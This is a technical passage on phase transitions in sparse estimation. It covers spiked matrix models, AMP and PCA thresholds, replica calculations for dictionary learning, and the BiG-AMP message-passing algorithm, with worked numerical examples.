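AMP works only at much lower noise than this, with Δ below about ρ² if the nonzero entries have random signs and below about eρ² (e ≈ 2.718) if they are all 1. At a density of one in a thousand with random signs, the best estimator tolerates about 36 times as much noise variance as AMP.

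Asymmetry, like sparsity, can cause a hard phase. According to the 2017 analysis, if the entries have mean zero, skewness above √2 is sufficient to make the transition at λ = 1 discontinuous. In *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation* (2018), Miolane likewise finds a hard phase for a two-valued distribution only when it is asymmetric enough.

### A case with numbers

Lesieur and colleagues study a spike with Gaussian nonzero entries at ρ = 0.1. If n = 20,000, the spike has 2,000 nonzero entries, so four million entries of the matrix carry signal. A typical signal in those entries is about 0.007, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or more.

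A guess that ignores the data has a mean squared error of 0.1. The best estimator starts to do better at Δ = 0.0153, which is λ ≈ 0.81. Its error drops there at once to about 0.056. PCA and AMP both start at Δ = 0.01, or λ = 1, but they improve very differently. The PCA error falls gradually from 0.1, whereas the AMP error drops almost immediately to about 0.028. Solving the fixed-point equation numerically at three noise levels gives these errors:

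| Noise variance Δ | Signal strength λ | Best possible | AMP | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.71 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.012 | 0.91 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.008 | 1.12 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.080 |

The PCA column assumes that the analyst scales the eigenvector to the best length. Applying the posterior mean to each of the eigenvector's entries would lower the last figure to about 0.06, still nearly three times the AMP error. PCA finds the spike at the same noise level as AMP but doesn't use the fact that most entries are zero.

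Lesieur and colleagues ran AMP on one random matrix of this size. The errors agreed closely with the predicted curves, both from an uninformed start and from a start at the true spike. The start at the true spike shows that the better solution exists between Δ = 0.01 and 0.0153 and that AMP stays at it once placed there.

The thresholds of PCA and AMP do not always match so closely. With random signs at ρ = 0.08, AMP gains a small overlap once Δ falls below ρ², but jumps to the good solution only at a slightly lower noise level. Between these two noise levels, both methods do better than random guessing, but neither is optimal.

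### Evidence that the hard region is hard

As in decoding, no theorem rules out a fast algorithm that beats AMP. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) calls AMP optimal among all polynomial-time algorithms for this model, but Lesieur and colleagues state this as a conjecture. A full proof would imply P ≠ NP, so the evidence has to be indirect.

One kind of evidence for computational hardness comes from reductions, which convert one problem into another. A well-known example uses the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. Nobody has found a fast method for small groups in several decades of trying. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed that a fast method for sparse PCA in its apparently hard regime would also solve planted clique in the regime where it seems hard. When the direction to be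 found has K nonzero entries among M, with K much smaller than M, exhaustive search needs on the order of K log M samples, while the best known fast methods need on the order of K². The hardness result assumes that planted clique is hard, and it gives scaling laws rather than exact thresholds.

Low-degree polynomials reach the exact thresholds. A low-degree estimator is a polynomial in the entries of Y of degree at most D. AMP is essentially a sum of such polynomials, and for problems like these, polynomials of degree about log n tend to do as well as the best known fast algorithms. So when polynomials of much higher degree fail, researchers treat this as a sign that no fast algorithm exists.

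*Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (Sohn and Wein, 2025) proved such a failure for the spiked matrix when the spike has independent entries with mean zero. Below the BBP threshold, polynomials of degree n^δ, for some constant δ > 0, do no better than ignoring the data. Above it, polynomials of degree about log n beat that baseline. Earlier results had covered only the easier task of detecting that a spike is present, or only polynomials of very low degree. When the spike's entries are 0 or 1, with a density that shrinks as n grows, the polynomials fail when Δ is above eρ², the limit the physicists had computed for AMP at small density.

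This is strong evidence for the hard region in the worked example, where the disputed noise levels are all above the BBP threshold in Δ. It is weaker evidence about the narrow band in the random-sign example, because AMP already beats a guess there and the question is whether a fast method could do better still. The rule linking degree to running time is also a heuristic, and Sohn and Wein cite distributions for which it fails. They also note that the physicists' methods struggle with tensor PCA, which replaces the matrix with an array of three or more dimensions, and that low-degree arguments are more reliable there. Because the two approaches are so different, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

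*The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) extends the approach by proving low-degree hardness for pairs of matrices with correlated spikes, including sparse spikes with random signs.

### From one factor to a dictionary

A dictionary with a single feature is already a spiked matrix, though a rectangular one. Let the feature's direction be a unit vector in M dimensions. Each of P samples is then this direction times a strength, plus noise of variance Δ in each coordinate. The 2017 analysis gives the point where PCA starts to find the direction, which in these terms is

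$$P > M\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}\right)^2,$$

where E[x²] is the mean square strength, zeros included. So a signal-strength threshold is also a sample threshold, and doubling the noise variance quadruples the data needed. When the strengths are very sparse, the gap between AMP and the best estimator carries over too. At a density of one in a thousand with random signs, AMP needs about 36 times as many samples as the best estimator. In this setting, extra data can move a problem out of the hard region.

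We can apply the formula to the running example by treating one feature as the signal and the other 255 as noise. The noise has a variance of about 0.29 per coordinate and the signal has a mean square strength of 0.073, so the formula gives a threshold of about 1,000 samples. The example has 262,144 samples, but PCA still cannot recover the dictionary. It returns at most 64 directions, and each is a mixture of many features because PCA uses only the covariance of the samples.

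Interference from other features shrinks as the analyst learns more, while the noise W does not, so treating that interference as noise is a mistake. In the spiked matrix, the number of factors is fixed, so at large n they barely interfere with one another and all the difficulty comes from W. The running example is hard only because of interference, since with one feature and no noise, a single active sample would reveal the direction exactly.

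Increasing the fixed rank makes the model more like a dictionary, but only partly. Lesieur and colleagues considered r factors that are all zero on the same rows and Gaussian elsewhere. As r grows, the best estimator identifies the nonzero rows almost perfectly and succeeds whenever Δ is below ρ, while AMP still needs Δ below ρ². At ρ = 0.1, the hard region then extends from Δ = 0.01 to Δ = 0.1, much wider than for one factor. This happens because the factors share a pattern of zeros, so the estimator can combine r readings to tell whether a row is active. In a dictionary, features switch on separately. The shared pattern also lets the factors rotate among themselves, so only their span is recoverable.

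The lower bound of Sohn and Wein allows the rank to grow with n, but it concerns estimating the product of the factors, not their individual columns.

The proofs of the replica formula also keep the rank fixed as n goes to infinity. In superposition, the number of factors exceeds the dimension and grows in proportion to it, so a single overlap must summarise ever more columns. Kabashima and colleagues extended the replica calculation to that case, but their formula, unlike the fixed-rank formula, is not exact.

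## The replica calculation for an unknown dictionary

Two groups of physicists independently derived the same thresholds for a dictionary whose size grows in proportion to the dimension. Sakata and Kabashima (2013) asked how many samples the best possible learner needs in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová published their results in *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning*. The five then wrote the longer 2016 paper together. All three papers use the replica method on the generative model Y = FX + W, with Gaussian dictionary entries and Gaussian strengths of variance 1 and density ρ.

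### The posterior and its partition function

Bayes' rule gives the probability of every candidate dictionary and set of codes once the samples are known:

$$P(F,X\mid Y) = \frac{1}{Z(Y)}\;P_F(F)\,P_X(X)\prod_{\mu,l}\mathcal N_\Delta\Big(y_{\mu l} - \sum_i F_{\mu i}X_{il}\Big).$$

Here P_F and P_X are the distributions that generated F and X, and 𝒩_Δ is the density of Gaussian noise with variance Δ. The constant Z(Y), which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the integral of everything to its right over all F and X, which equals the probability density of the data under the model.

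Most of what we want to know is contained in ln Z. If we add to the exponent a small reward for agreeing with the true dictionary, the derivative of ln Z with respect to that reward is the average agreement under the posterior. The logarithm grows like N², so the theory works with the free entropy

$$\phi = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathbb E\,[\ln Z(Y)],$$

where the average runs over random dictionaries, codes and noise. The calculation assumes that in a large problem a single data set gives almost exactly this average.

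Averaging Z itself would be easier, since the average could move inside the integral, but it would give the wrong answer. Suppose Z is e^{N²} for nearly every data set and e^{3N²} for a fraction e^{−N²} of them. The average of Z is then about e^{2N²}, and it comes almost entirely from data sets too rare to occur in practice. The average of ln Z stays close to N², the typical value. So the logarithm has to stay inside the average, which prevents the average from moving inside the integral. Sakata and Kabashima face the same difficulty with the posterior mean of D, which is a ratio whose denominator is a sum of exponentially many terms that all depend on the data.

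### Copies of the problem

The replica method replaces the logarithm with powers, using the identity

$$\mathbb E[\ln Z] = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^n]-1}{n}.$$

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is a product of n identical integrals, which we can write as one integral over n copies, or replicas, of the unknowns, (F¹, X¹), (F², X²) and so on, all with the same Y. No denominator or logarithm remains, and the average over Y becomes a Gaussian integral.

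The true dictionary and codes join in as one more copy. Since the analyst's model matches the process that generated the data, the density of Y is Z(Y), and so

$$\mathbb E[Z^n] = \int Z(Y)^{n+1}\,dY.$$

Copy 0 is the ground truth, but it enters the formula in the same way as the other copies. The copies are independent until we integrate over Y, which couples them because two dictionaries that both fit the same data tend to resemble each other.

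### From matrices to overlaps

How strongly the copies are coupled depends only on how much they resemble each other. For copies a and b, define the overlaps

$$q_F^{ab} = \frac1M\sum_{\mu,i}F^a_{\mu i}F^b_{\mu i},\qquad q_X^{ab} = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{i,l}X^a_{il}X^b_{il}.$$

The likelihood of each entry of Y depends on copy a only through the noiseless prediction z^a = ΣF^aX^a. Each prediction is a sum of N small terms, so the calculation treats the predictions of the n + 1 copies as jointly Gaussian, with covariance q_F^{ab} q_X^{ab} between copies a and b. It also treats predictions for different entries of Y as independent. This neglects important correlations, as *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) points out, so the result is an approximation.

 

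Once the overlaps are fixed, the integral over millions of matrix entries becomes an integral over two small matrices of overlaps, each with n + 1 rows and columns:

$$\mathbb E[Z^n] \approx \int dq_F\,dq_X\;\exp\Big\{N^2\big[\alpha\pi\,A(q_F,q_X) + \alpha\,B(q_F) + \pi\,C(q_X)\big]\Big\}.$$

Multiplied by N², the coefficients give the number of entries in the data (απN² = MP), the dictionary (αN² = MN) and the codes (πN² = NP). A measures how well copies with the given overlaps can agree on one entry of Y. B and C measure how many dictionaries and codes have those overlaps. High overlaps make agreement easier, but few matrices have them. Because N² multiplies the whole bracket, a single choice of overlaps dominates the integral, and finding it is an optimisation problem.

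### The replica-symmetric ansatz

The limit n → 0 now causes trouble, because a matrix cannot have half a row. The calculation therefore guesses the form of the dominant overlaps. Since the copies are interchangeable, it assumes that every pair of copies has the same overlap. This is the replica-symmetric ansatz. For the dictionary it leaves three numbers:

- Q_F, the overlap of a copy with itself;
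- q_F, the overlap between two different copies;
- m_F, the overlap between a copy and the truth.

The codes have three more, and each of the six has an auxiliary variable that enforces its definition. The exponent is then an explicit function of n and these twelve numbers. The calculation derives this function for whole-number n and then sets n to zero in it. Nobody has justified this step in general.

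The Nishimori identities eliminate most of the twelve unknowns. Suppose we generate a true dictionary and codes, generate Y from them, and then draw one sample from the posterior. Given Y, the truth also follows the posterior distribution, so the pair (truth, sample) has the same statistics as a pair of independent posterior samples. The overlap of a sample with the truth therefore equals the overlap between two samples, which gives m_F = q_F and m_X = q_X. A sample also has the same average size as the truth, so Q_F = 1 and Q_X = ρ. This leaves two unknowns, m_F and m_X.

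The identities also support the replica-symmetric ansatz. Kabashima and colleagues argue that the overlap with the truth settles on one value as N grows, because its fluctuations shrink. The identities then imply that the overlap between two samples also settles on one value, as replica symmetry requires. This argument assumes that the analyst knows the true distributions. If the analyst uses the wrong distributions, the symmetry can break, and the formulas would need revision.

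The overlaps also require the columns to be in the right order. Sakata and Kabashima sort the columns by the sum of their entries and make each sum positive, which fixes the order and signs.

### Two equations

The dictionary overlap m_F runs from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), and the code overlap m_X runs from 0 to ρ. The mean squared errors are 1 − m_F per rescaled dictionary entry and ρ − m_X per code entry. Setting the derivatives of the exponent to zero gives, for Gaussian noise,

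$$V = \Delta + \rho - m_F m_X,$$

$$m_X = \rho - \mathrm{mmse}\!\left(\frac{V}{\alpha m_F}\right),\qquad m_F = \frac{\pi m_X}{\pi m_X + V}.$$

V is the variance that the current estimates leave unexplained in one coordinate of a sample. Each coordinate has variance ρ + Δ, and the estimates explain m_F m_X of it. The function mmse gives the smallest mean squared error in estimating a single strength, as in the spiked matrix model.

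The second line describes two scalar problems. The learner estimates a strength by combining M coordinates of one sample, using an imperfect direction, which gives a reading with noise variance V/(αm_F). It estimates a dictionary entry by combining P samples, using imperfect codes, which gives a reading with noise variance V/(πm_X). If the dictionary is known, m_F is 1 and the equation for the codes reduces to the state evolution of the decoding problem. Otherwise, improving the estimate of either the dictionary or the codes improves the other. Iterating the equations from almost zero overlap also predicts the behavior of a message-passing algorithm that estimates both.

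When the equations have more than one solution, the free entropy ranks them. Write s_F = πm_X/V and s_X = αm_F/V for the signal-to-noise ratios of the two readings, and I(s) for the information that a reading carries about one strength. Apart from a constant, the free entropy of Kabashima and colleagues rearranges to

$$\phi = -\frac{\alpha\pi}{2}\ln V - \frac{\alpha}{2}\big[\ln(1+s_F) - s_F(1-m_F)\big] - \pi\Big[I(s_X) - \tfrac12 s_X(\rho-m_X)\Big].$$

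The first term increases as the unexplained variance shrinks, and the other two are penalties for the information needed to specify the dictionary and the codes. A solution with free entropy φ has posterior weight proportional to e^{N²φ}, so the solution with the largest φ describes the best possible estimator. The simplified formula for this model in the 2016 paper has the wrong overall sign, and using it as printed would reverse the ranking of the solutions. The potential in the 2013 paper by Krzakala and colleagues has the correct sign.

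### Success, failure and a middle solution

Sakata and Kabashima solve the equations without noise for α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, meaning there are twice as many features as dimensions and a fifth of the features are active. They find three kinds of solution.

The success solution has m_F = 1 and m_X = ρ, so both matrices are exactly right. To see where it is stable, suppose the errors are tiny. An active strength then has an error equal to its reading's noise, so the code error is ρV/α. The dictionary error is V/(πρ), which adds V/π to the unexplained variance. After one pass the unexplained variance is

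$$V_{\text{new}} = V\left(\frac{\rho}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\pi}\right).$$

The errors shrink if the bracket is below 1, which rearranges to the counting bound π > α/(α − ρ), or π > 1.67 here. The terms ρ/α and 1/π are the fractions of the data needed to determine the codes and the dictionary, respectively.

The free entropy gives the same number. Near perfect recovery,

$$\phi \approx \tfrac12\,(\alpha\pi - \alpha - \rho\pi)\,\ln\frac1V.$$

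Multiplied by N², the bracket is the number of equations minus the number of unknowns. Without noise, V goes to zero in the success solution, so its free entropy goes to plus infinity once equations outnumber unknowns, while that of every other solution stays finite. The success solution therefore dominates as soon as it becomes stable. According to this calculation, the necessary bound from the counting argument is also sufficient.

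Earlier guarantees required far more samples. Sakata and Kabashima cite a theorem by Michal Aharon and colleagues that requires k + 1 samples for every way to choose k features out of N. For 8 active features out of 256, that is nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ samples.

The failure solution has m_F = m_X = 0, meaning the estimates contain no information beyond the prior. It is always a solution, because estimating the codes requires some information about the dictionary, and vice versa. It is stable only up to π = 2.0.

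The middle solution, which has partial overlap, splits off from the failure solution at π = 2.0 and improves as samples are added. A posterior mean with overlap m_F has a cosine of √m_F with the true column. Solving the equations numerically gives a cosine of about 0.6 at π = 2.5, 0.78 at π = 2.9 and 0.90 at π = 3.5. At π = 3.84 the middle solution vanishes, and the overlap jumps to 1.

| Samples per feature (α = 0.5, ρ = 0.2, no noise) | Stable solutions | Best possible estimator | Reached from an uninformed start |
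|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.67 | failure | failure | failure |
| 1.67 to 2.0 | success, failure | success | failure |
| 2.0 to 3.84 | success, middle | success | middle |
| above 3.84 | success | success | success |

The hard region runs from π = 1.67 to π = 3.84. With 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, 1,670 samples would determine the dictionary, but message passing would need 3,840. Between π = 2.0 and π = 3.84, message passing learns the dictionary only partially. This middle solution would pass as full recovery from about π = 3.8 by the criterion Plascencia uses, a cosine of at least 0.95, although its code error there is still more than a fifth of the code variance.

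Sakata and Kabashima also considered a learner that assumes a density 0.8 or 1.5 times the true one. The zero-error solution exists for this learner too. This matters in practice because nobody knows the density of a real data set in advance.

### When the failure solution loses its grip

The limit of 2.0 has a simple derivation, which also covers noise. Suppose both overlaps are tiny. The unexplained variance is then the full variance of a coordinate, Δ + ρ, and the dictionary equation becomes

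$$m_F \approx \frac{\pi}{\Delta+\rho}\,m_X.$$

The readings of the strengths are so noisy that the posterior mean is just a small multiple of the reading, as in the spiked matrix, and the code equation becomes

$$m_X \approx \frac{\alpha\rho^2}{\Delta+\rho}\,m_F.$$

One round trip multiplies the overlap by απρ²/(Δ + ρ)². If this factor is below 1, any slight initial agreement with the truth dies out. If it is above 1, the agreement grows. The boundary is

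$$\pi_F = \frac{(\Delta+\rho)^2}{\alpha\rho^2}.$$

Without noise the density cancels and π_F = 1/α. Noise as strong as the signal, Δ = ρ, makes it four times larger.

PCA gives the same value, π_F, for a single feature when the other features are treated as noise. This follows from substituting the noise variance ρ + Δ and the column's squared length α into the sample threshold for one factor. The values agree because the learner has no information about the other features at the start of learning, so they do act as noise.

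Making the codes sparser does not lower this limit, because each feature's average signal and the interference from the other features shrink in the same proportion.

### The phase diagram

Changing the density at fixed α = 0.5 moves the two thresholds apart. The entries for ρ = 0.1 and 0.3 in the last column below come from solving the equations numerically.

| Density ρ | Identifiability threshold | Algorithmic threshold |
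|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 2.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.84 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | about 28 |
| 0.317 | 2.73 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 5 | none |

At the dense end, the algorithmic threshold diverges because decoding fails even with the true dictionary. With unlimited samples, the dictionary overlap tends to 1 and the equations reduce to those for a known dictionary. At α = 0.5, AMP with a known dictionary and Gaussian strengths gets stuck once ρ exceeds 0.317. The middle solution then remains at any sample size, and a learner that cannot decode the codes with the true dictionary cannot learn that dictionary from them. The best possible estimator succeeds up to ρ = 0.5, so between 0.317 and 0.5 the problem is solvable in principle but hard at every sample size.

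As the density approaches zero, determining the codes uses up almost none of the data, so the counting bound falls to one sample per feature. Message passing still needs 1/α = 2 samples per feature to escape the failure solution, whatever the density, a gap that Kabashima and colleagues call striking. A sample with a single active feature would show that feature's direction outright, but such samples don't occur in the proportional limit, because at any fixed density the number of active features per sample grows with N.

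The main trap is the failure solution at low density and the middle solution at higher density. At ρ = 0.1, the overlap stays close to zero up to π = 2.04 and then jumps to 1, with hardly any partial learning. At ρ = 0.2, partial learning occurs over a wide range of π.

Some prior knowledge of the dictionary narrows the hard region. Both the 2013 and the 2016 papers consider an analyst who starts with a noisy copy of F, in which the noise has η times the variance of the signal. The identifiability threshold stays at α/(α − ρ) for every positive η. The algorithmic threshold falls as η shrinks and, at densities below 0.317, reaches the identifiability threshold as η approaches zero. Even a copy that is almost all noise can help. At ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, Kabashima and colleagues find a sharp change at η ≈ 68. If the copy is noisier than that, the error jumps down from nearly its uninformed value,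 whereas with a less noisy copy it has already fallen to a low value before the final jump.

### What noise does

With noise, the success solution no longer has zero error. Repeating the calculation for small errors gives an unexplained variance of

$$V = \frac{\Delta}{1 - \rho/\alpha - 1/\pi}.$$

At α = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and π = 5 this is 2.5Δ, and the code error is about Δ. Kabashima and colleagues find that the jump persists at low noise, weakens as the noise grows and eventually disappears. Beyond that point, they find that the error falls smoothly with the number of samples and message passing is optimal everywhere. For these values of α and ρ, there is no jump at Δ = 0.01. When the equations are solved numerically, the jump disappears at roughly Δ = 0.001, which is half a per cent of the variance of a coordinate.

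Much less noise is enough to move the identifiability threshold. The learner must determine which entries of X are nonzero, and at ρ = 0.2 this takes 0.5 nats per entry, or about N² nats in total at π = 2. Without noise, each surplus equation supplies unlimited information, so this requirement doesn't matter. With noise, a surplus equation supplies only ½ ln(1/V) nats, and at π = 2 there are 0.1N² surplus equations. The success solution has a higher free entropy than the failure solution only if Δ is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at π = 2, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ at π = 3.

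The threshold of 1.67 therefore applies to essentially noiseless data. Realistic noise raises the identifiability threshold towards the algorithmic one, which rises only from 3.84 to about 4.2 before the two merge. The algorithmic threshold is therefore the more useful guide to how much data a learner needs when measurements are noisy.

### More dimensions than features

The same equations cover the case with fewer features than dimensions or samples, where α and π both exceed 1. This is sparse PCA with an extensive rank, in contrast to the fixed number of factors in the spiked matrix. If the data matrix is square, so that α = π, the counting bound becomes

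$$\alpha = \pi > 1 + \rho.$$

For 1,000 factors with half of the codes nonzero, a noiseless 1,500 by 1,500 matrix is just large enough to determine the factors. The failure solution becomes unstable when απ exceeds 1, which happens before the matrix reaches that size, so only the middle solution can trap message passing. Kabashima and colleagues find a fairly small gap between the two thresholds.

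They also treat blind source separation, where a few sensors record many sources for a long time. With ten time points per source, the sources are identifiable if ρ is below 0.9α, and message passing again works only at somewhat lower densities.

### The running example

For the running example (α = 0.25, ρ = 1/32, no noise), the identifiability threshold is the counting bound found earlier, π ≈ 1.14, or about 293 samples. The failure solution is stable up to π = 1/α = 4, or 1,024 samples. Between about 293 and 1,024 samples, the data determine the dictionary, but message passing from an uninformed start learns nothing.

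The value 4 is only a lower bound on the algorithmic threshold. Above it the failure solution is unstable, but a middle solution could still trap the algorithm, as it does between 2.0 and 3.84 in Sakata and Kabashima's example. With Gaussian strengths, solving the equations for this α and ρ gives a threshold of about 4.02, so the middle solution barely changes it at this low density.

The closed formulas assume codes with mean zero, but the strengths in the example are uniform between 1 and 2. Subtracting the average sample from the data makes the mean zero, and the derivation then gives π_F = 1/α for any distribution of strengths with finite variance. The location of a middle solution depends on the distribution, though, so the exact algorithmic threshold for uniform strengths would have to be calculated separately.

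Plascencia's training set, with 1,024 samples for each feature, is about 250 times larger than the algorithmic threshold for Gaussian strengths.

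## Message passing that estimates dictionary and codes together

The algorithmic thresholds of the replica calculation apply to an extension of AMP that updates the dictionary as well as the codes. Parker, Schniter and Cevher (2013), in *Bilinear Generalized Approximate Message Passing*, developed a general version, BiG-AMP, for problems where the data depend on the product of two unknown matrices. Krzakala and colleagues published a more compact version for Gaussian noise the same year, and Kabashima and colleagues later gave the full derivation.

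### One pass of the loop

The inputs are the samples Y, the noise variance Δ and the distribution of strengths, including the density. The outputs are estimates F̂ of the dictionary and X̂ of the codes, with a measure of their uncertainty. Four averages summarise the state of the estimates:

- q_X is the mean square of the entries of X̂, and c is the average variance that remains in a code entry;
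- q_F is N times the mean square of the entries of F̂, and s is N times the average variance that remains in a dictionary entry.

With no information, q_F and q_X are 0, s is 1 and c is ρ. With perfect estimates, c and s are 0.

Each pass first computes the unexplained variance V and the residual R:

$$V = \Delta + c\,q_F + s\,q_X + c\,s,$$

$$R = Y - \hat F\hat X + \frac{c\,q_F + s\,q_X}{V_{\text{old}}}\,R_{\text{old}}.$$

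The last term is an Onsager correction, as in decoding. The pass then turns the residual into a noisy reading of every code entry and every dictionary entry:

$$H_X = \Big(1-\frac{s}{q_F}\Big)\hat X + \frac{\hat F^\top R}{\alpha q_F}, \qquad H_F = \Big(1-\frac{c}{q_X}\Big)\hat F + \frac{R\hat X^\top}{P q_X}.$$

The readings have noise variances τ_X = V/(αq_F) and τ_F = V/(πq_X), the second in units where a dictionary entry has variance 1. Finally, the pass applies the two denoisers:

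$$\hat X \leftarrow f_X(H_X), \qquad \hat F \leftarrow \frac{H_F}{1+\tau_F}.$$

Here f_X is the posterior-mean denoiser from the decoding problem. The denoiser for the dictionary is simple because the dictionary entries are Gaussian. The new uncertainties are c = τ_X⟨f_X′⟩ and s = τ_F/(1 + τ_F), and the next pass starts from these values.

The product RX̂ᵀ averages the residual over samples, weighting each sample by the feature's estimated strength in it. If the samples containing feature i share something that the current direction does not explain, the average moves the direction towards it. The factors 1 − s/q_F and 1 − c/q_X remove another kind of feedback. The previous pass used the residual to compute F̂, so F̂ᵀR contains a multiple of the squared residual, which would otherwise be counted as evidence for the current codes. With the true dictionary, s is 0 and q_F is 1, so the code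 update reduces to the decoding loop.

Nearly all the computation is in three matrix products, F̂X̂, F̂ᵀR and RX̂ᵀ, each of which takes MNP multiplications. In the proportional limit, a pass takes on the order of N³ multiplications. In the running example, a pass takes about 13 billion multiplications with the full training set and about 50 million with about 1,030 samples, near the algorithmic threshold. The most general form of BiG-AMP tracks a separate variance for every entry and needs ten matrix products per pass. Parker and colleagues reduce this to three by using a single average variance for each matrix, as above.

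### Where the loop comes from

The loop is a compressed form of belief propagation, a general method for computing the probability distributions of many linked unknowns. In dictionary learning, each entry of Y depends on N dictionary entries and N code entries. We can represent this as a graph with a node for each unknown and each entry of Y, and a link between each entry of Y and the unknowns it depends on. The message from an unknown to an entry of Y is the distribution of the unknown given all the other entries of Y. The message in the other direction is the likelihood of that entry of Y as a function of the unknown, averaged over the other 2N − 1 unknowns it depends on.

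Exact belief propagation is hopeless at this size. The running example has 8.6 billion links, and each message to an unknown requires an integral over 511 variables. Three simplifications make it practical:

1. A data point is a sum of many small terms, so by the central limit theorem only the mean and variance of each term matter. Every integral becomes Gaussian.
2. The messages to the unknowns then also become Gaussian, so each message needs only two numbers.
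3. The messages from one unknown to its many data points are almost identical, because each omits only one data point. A single estimate can replace them all if the small differences, which add up over N terms, go into a correction. This produces the Onsager terms.

Kabashima and colleagues count 2NMP messages before the last step and 2N(M + P) after it. In the running example, the number falls from billions to about 134 million.

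Belief propagation is exact on graphs without loops, but this graph has many. Kabashima and colleagues argue that the method should still be exact as the problem size goes to infinity, provided that the messages arriving at a node are nearly independent. Proofs for decoding with a known dictionary support this, but they had no proof for an unknown dictionary.

### Breaking the symmetry between features

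If the dictionary and codes both have mean zero, the natural uninformed initialization sets both estimates to zero, and message passing leaves them there. This fixed point is the failure solution of the replica calculation.

The same problem arises with starting points other than zero. Nothing in the model distinguishes one feature from another, so each pass treats them all alike. If the columns of F̂ are all the same and the rows of X̂ are all the same, they will stay that way after any number of passes, however much data there is. The true dictionary has N! equivalent orderings, and the algorithm has to settle on one of them, just as a cooling magnet settles on one direction although none is preferred.

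A random start supplies the initial differences. Suppose we pair each random column with a true feature in some fixed order. For a matrix of M × N entries, the cosine between the whole random dictionary and the true one is then typically about 1/√(MN), or 0.008 in the running example. The overlap m_F is the square of this, about 1/(MN). While the overlap is small, each round trip from dictionary to codes and back multiplies it by π/π_F, where π_F is the sample ratio at which the failure solution becomes unstable. Escape therefore takes roughly

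$$\frac{\ln(MN)}{\ln(\pi/\pi_F)}$$

round trips, each of which is two passes when both matrices update at once. With 10 per cent more samples than π_F, this is about 100 round trips. With twice as many it is 14, and with the full training set of the running example it is about two.

This estimate is rough for small problems, because another pairing of the columns will agree better than the fixed one. State evolution also does not account for the fact that, in finite problems, two estimated columns can start moving towards the same true feature, which leaves another feature without a column.

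The scale of the random start also matters. A posterior mean that barely overlaps with the true dictionary should be tiny, but a random draw from the prior is as large as the true dictionary, so the algorithm would treat its starting estimate as far more accurate than it is. For matrix completion (filling in a matrix's missing entries), Parker and colleagues draw the starting estimates from the prior but set the initial variances to ten times the prior variance, which gives the data more weight in the first few passes. They found that starting from a singular value decomposition of the data was rarely worth the extra computation.

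### Blind calibration

An analyst who starts with a noisy copy of F, which narrows the hard region in the replica calculation, does not need to break the symmetry from nothing. In this problem, known as blind calibration, the copy is

$$F' = \frac{F + \sqrt{\eta}\,W'}{\sqrt{1+\eta}},$$

where W′ is a random matrix with the same statistics as F. The name comes from measuring devices whose response is known only approximately, and which the engineer has to calibrate using unknown signals. A column of the copy has a cosine of 1/√(1 + η) with the true direction, which is 0.995 at η = 0.01, 0.71 at η = 1 and 0.10 at η = 100. Decoding with a known dictionary corresponds to η = 0, and dictionary learning is the limit of large η.

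Only the dictionary's denoiser changes:

$$\hat F \leftarrow \frac{H_F + \tau_F\,F'\sqrt{1+\eta}/\eta}{1+\tau_F(1+1/\eta)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the reading and the copy, corrected for the copy's noise. The noisier the reading (larger τ_F), the more weight the copy gets. As η grows, the copy's contribution vanishes and the formula approaches the one for an unknown dictionary. The starting overlap is m_F = 1/(1 + η), so the symmetry is already broken and each column is matched to a feature.

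### Why the plain loop often diverges

Kabashima and colleagues warn that the loop, run as derived, often fails to converge. One cause is that it updates both matrices at the same time. Suppose, in the scalar case, that y = fx = 1 and both estimates start at 0.9. The best value of each, given the other, is 1.11. Updating both gives a product of 1.23 instead of 1, and the next update returns both to 0.9. The estimates oscillate forever, although updating only one would give the right product immediately. In the real algorithm, the Onsager terms and the priors reduce this oscillation but don't always prevent it.

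A second cause is a nonzero mean. Suppose the codes are known and samples are plentiful, so that only the dictionary has to be estimated. The loop then corrects each feature's direction as if the other features' codes were unrelated to its own. But strengths in the running example are never negative, so any two rows of X have a positive cosine, about 0.03. Each feature overlaps this way with 255 others. If the estimates of all 256 features are too large by the same amount in some coordinate, each update corrects for the whole shared error, and together the updates overshoot. The shared error changes sign and grows by a factor of 255 × 0.03 ≈ 7.7 per pass.

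The same argument applies to the codes when the dictionary's entries have a nonzero mean, since its columns then have positive cosines with each other. Here the multiplier also includes a factor of the average slope of f_X, which is small because the denoiser shrinks most entries to nearly zero. Close to the solution this slope is about ρ, so in the running example a feature's cosines with the others would have to add up to about 32 before the shared error grew. The slope is larger in earlier passes, which makes them less stable. For any fixed ratio of mean to standard deviation, the sum of cosines grows with N, so a large enough problem always becomes unstable. Kabashima and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that dictionary entries have a mean of order 1/N, much smaller than their typical size of 1/√N.

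Correlations cause the same instability on a smaller scale. A group of 100 features with similar directions, or a group that tends to be active together, can have a large sum of cosines within the group even when the means are zero.

The third cause is a wrong prior. When the analyst's distributions are correct, the Nishimori identities hold and the mean squared residual r² equals the predicted variance V. The full derivation gives the precision of a code reading (the inverse of its variance) as

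$$\frac{1}{\tau_X} = \frac{\alpha}{V}\Big[q_F + s\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{V}\Big)\Big].$$

If r² = V, this reduces to the simpler αq_F/V in the loop above. If the prior is wrong and r² exceeds V, the precision falls and can become negative, which would imply an impossible negative variance. Early in learning, for example when q_F = 0.01 and s = 0.99, a residual slightly more than 1 per cent above the prediction is enough to make the precision negative.

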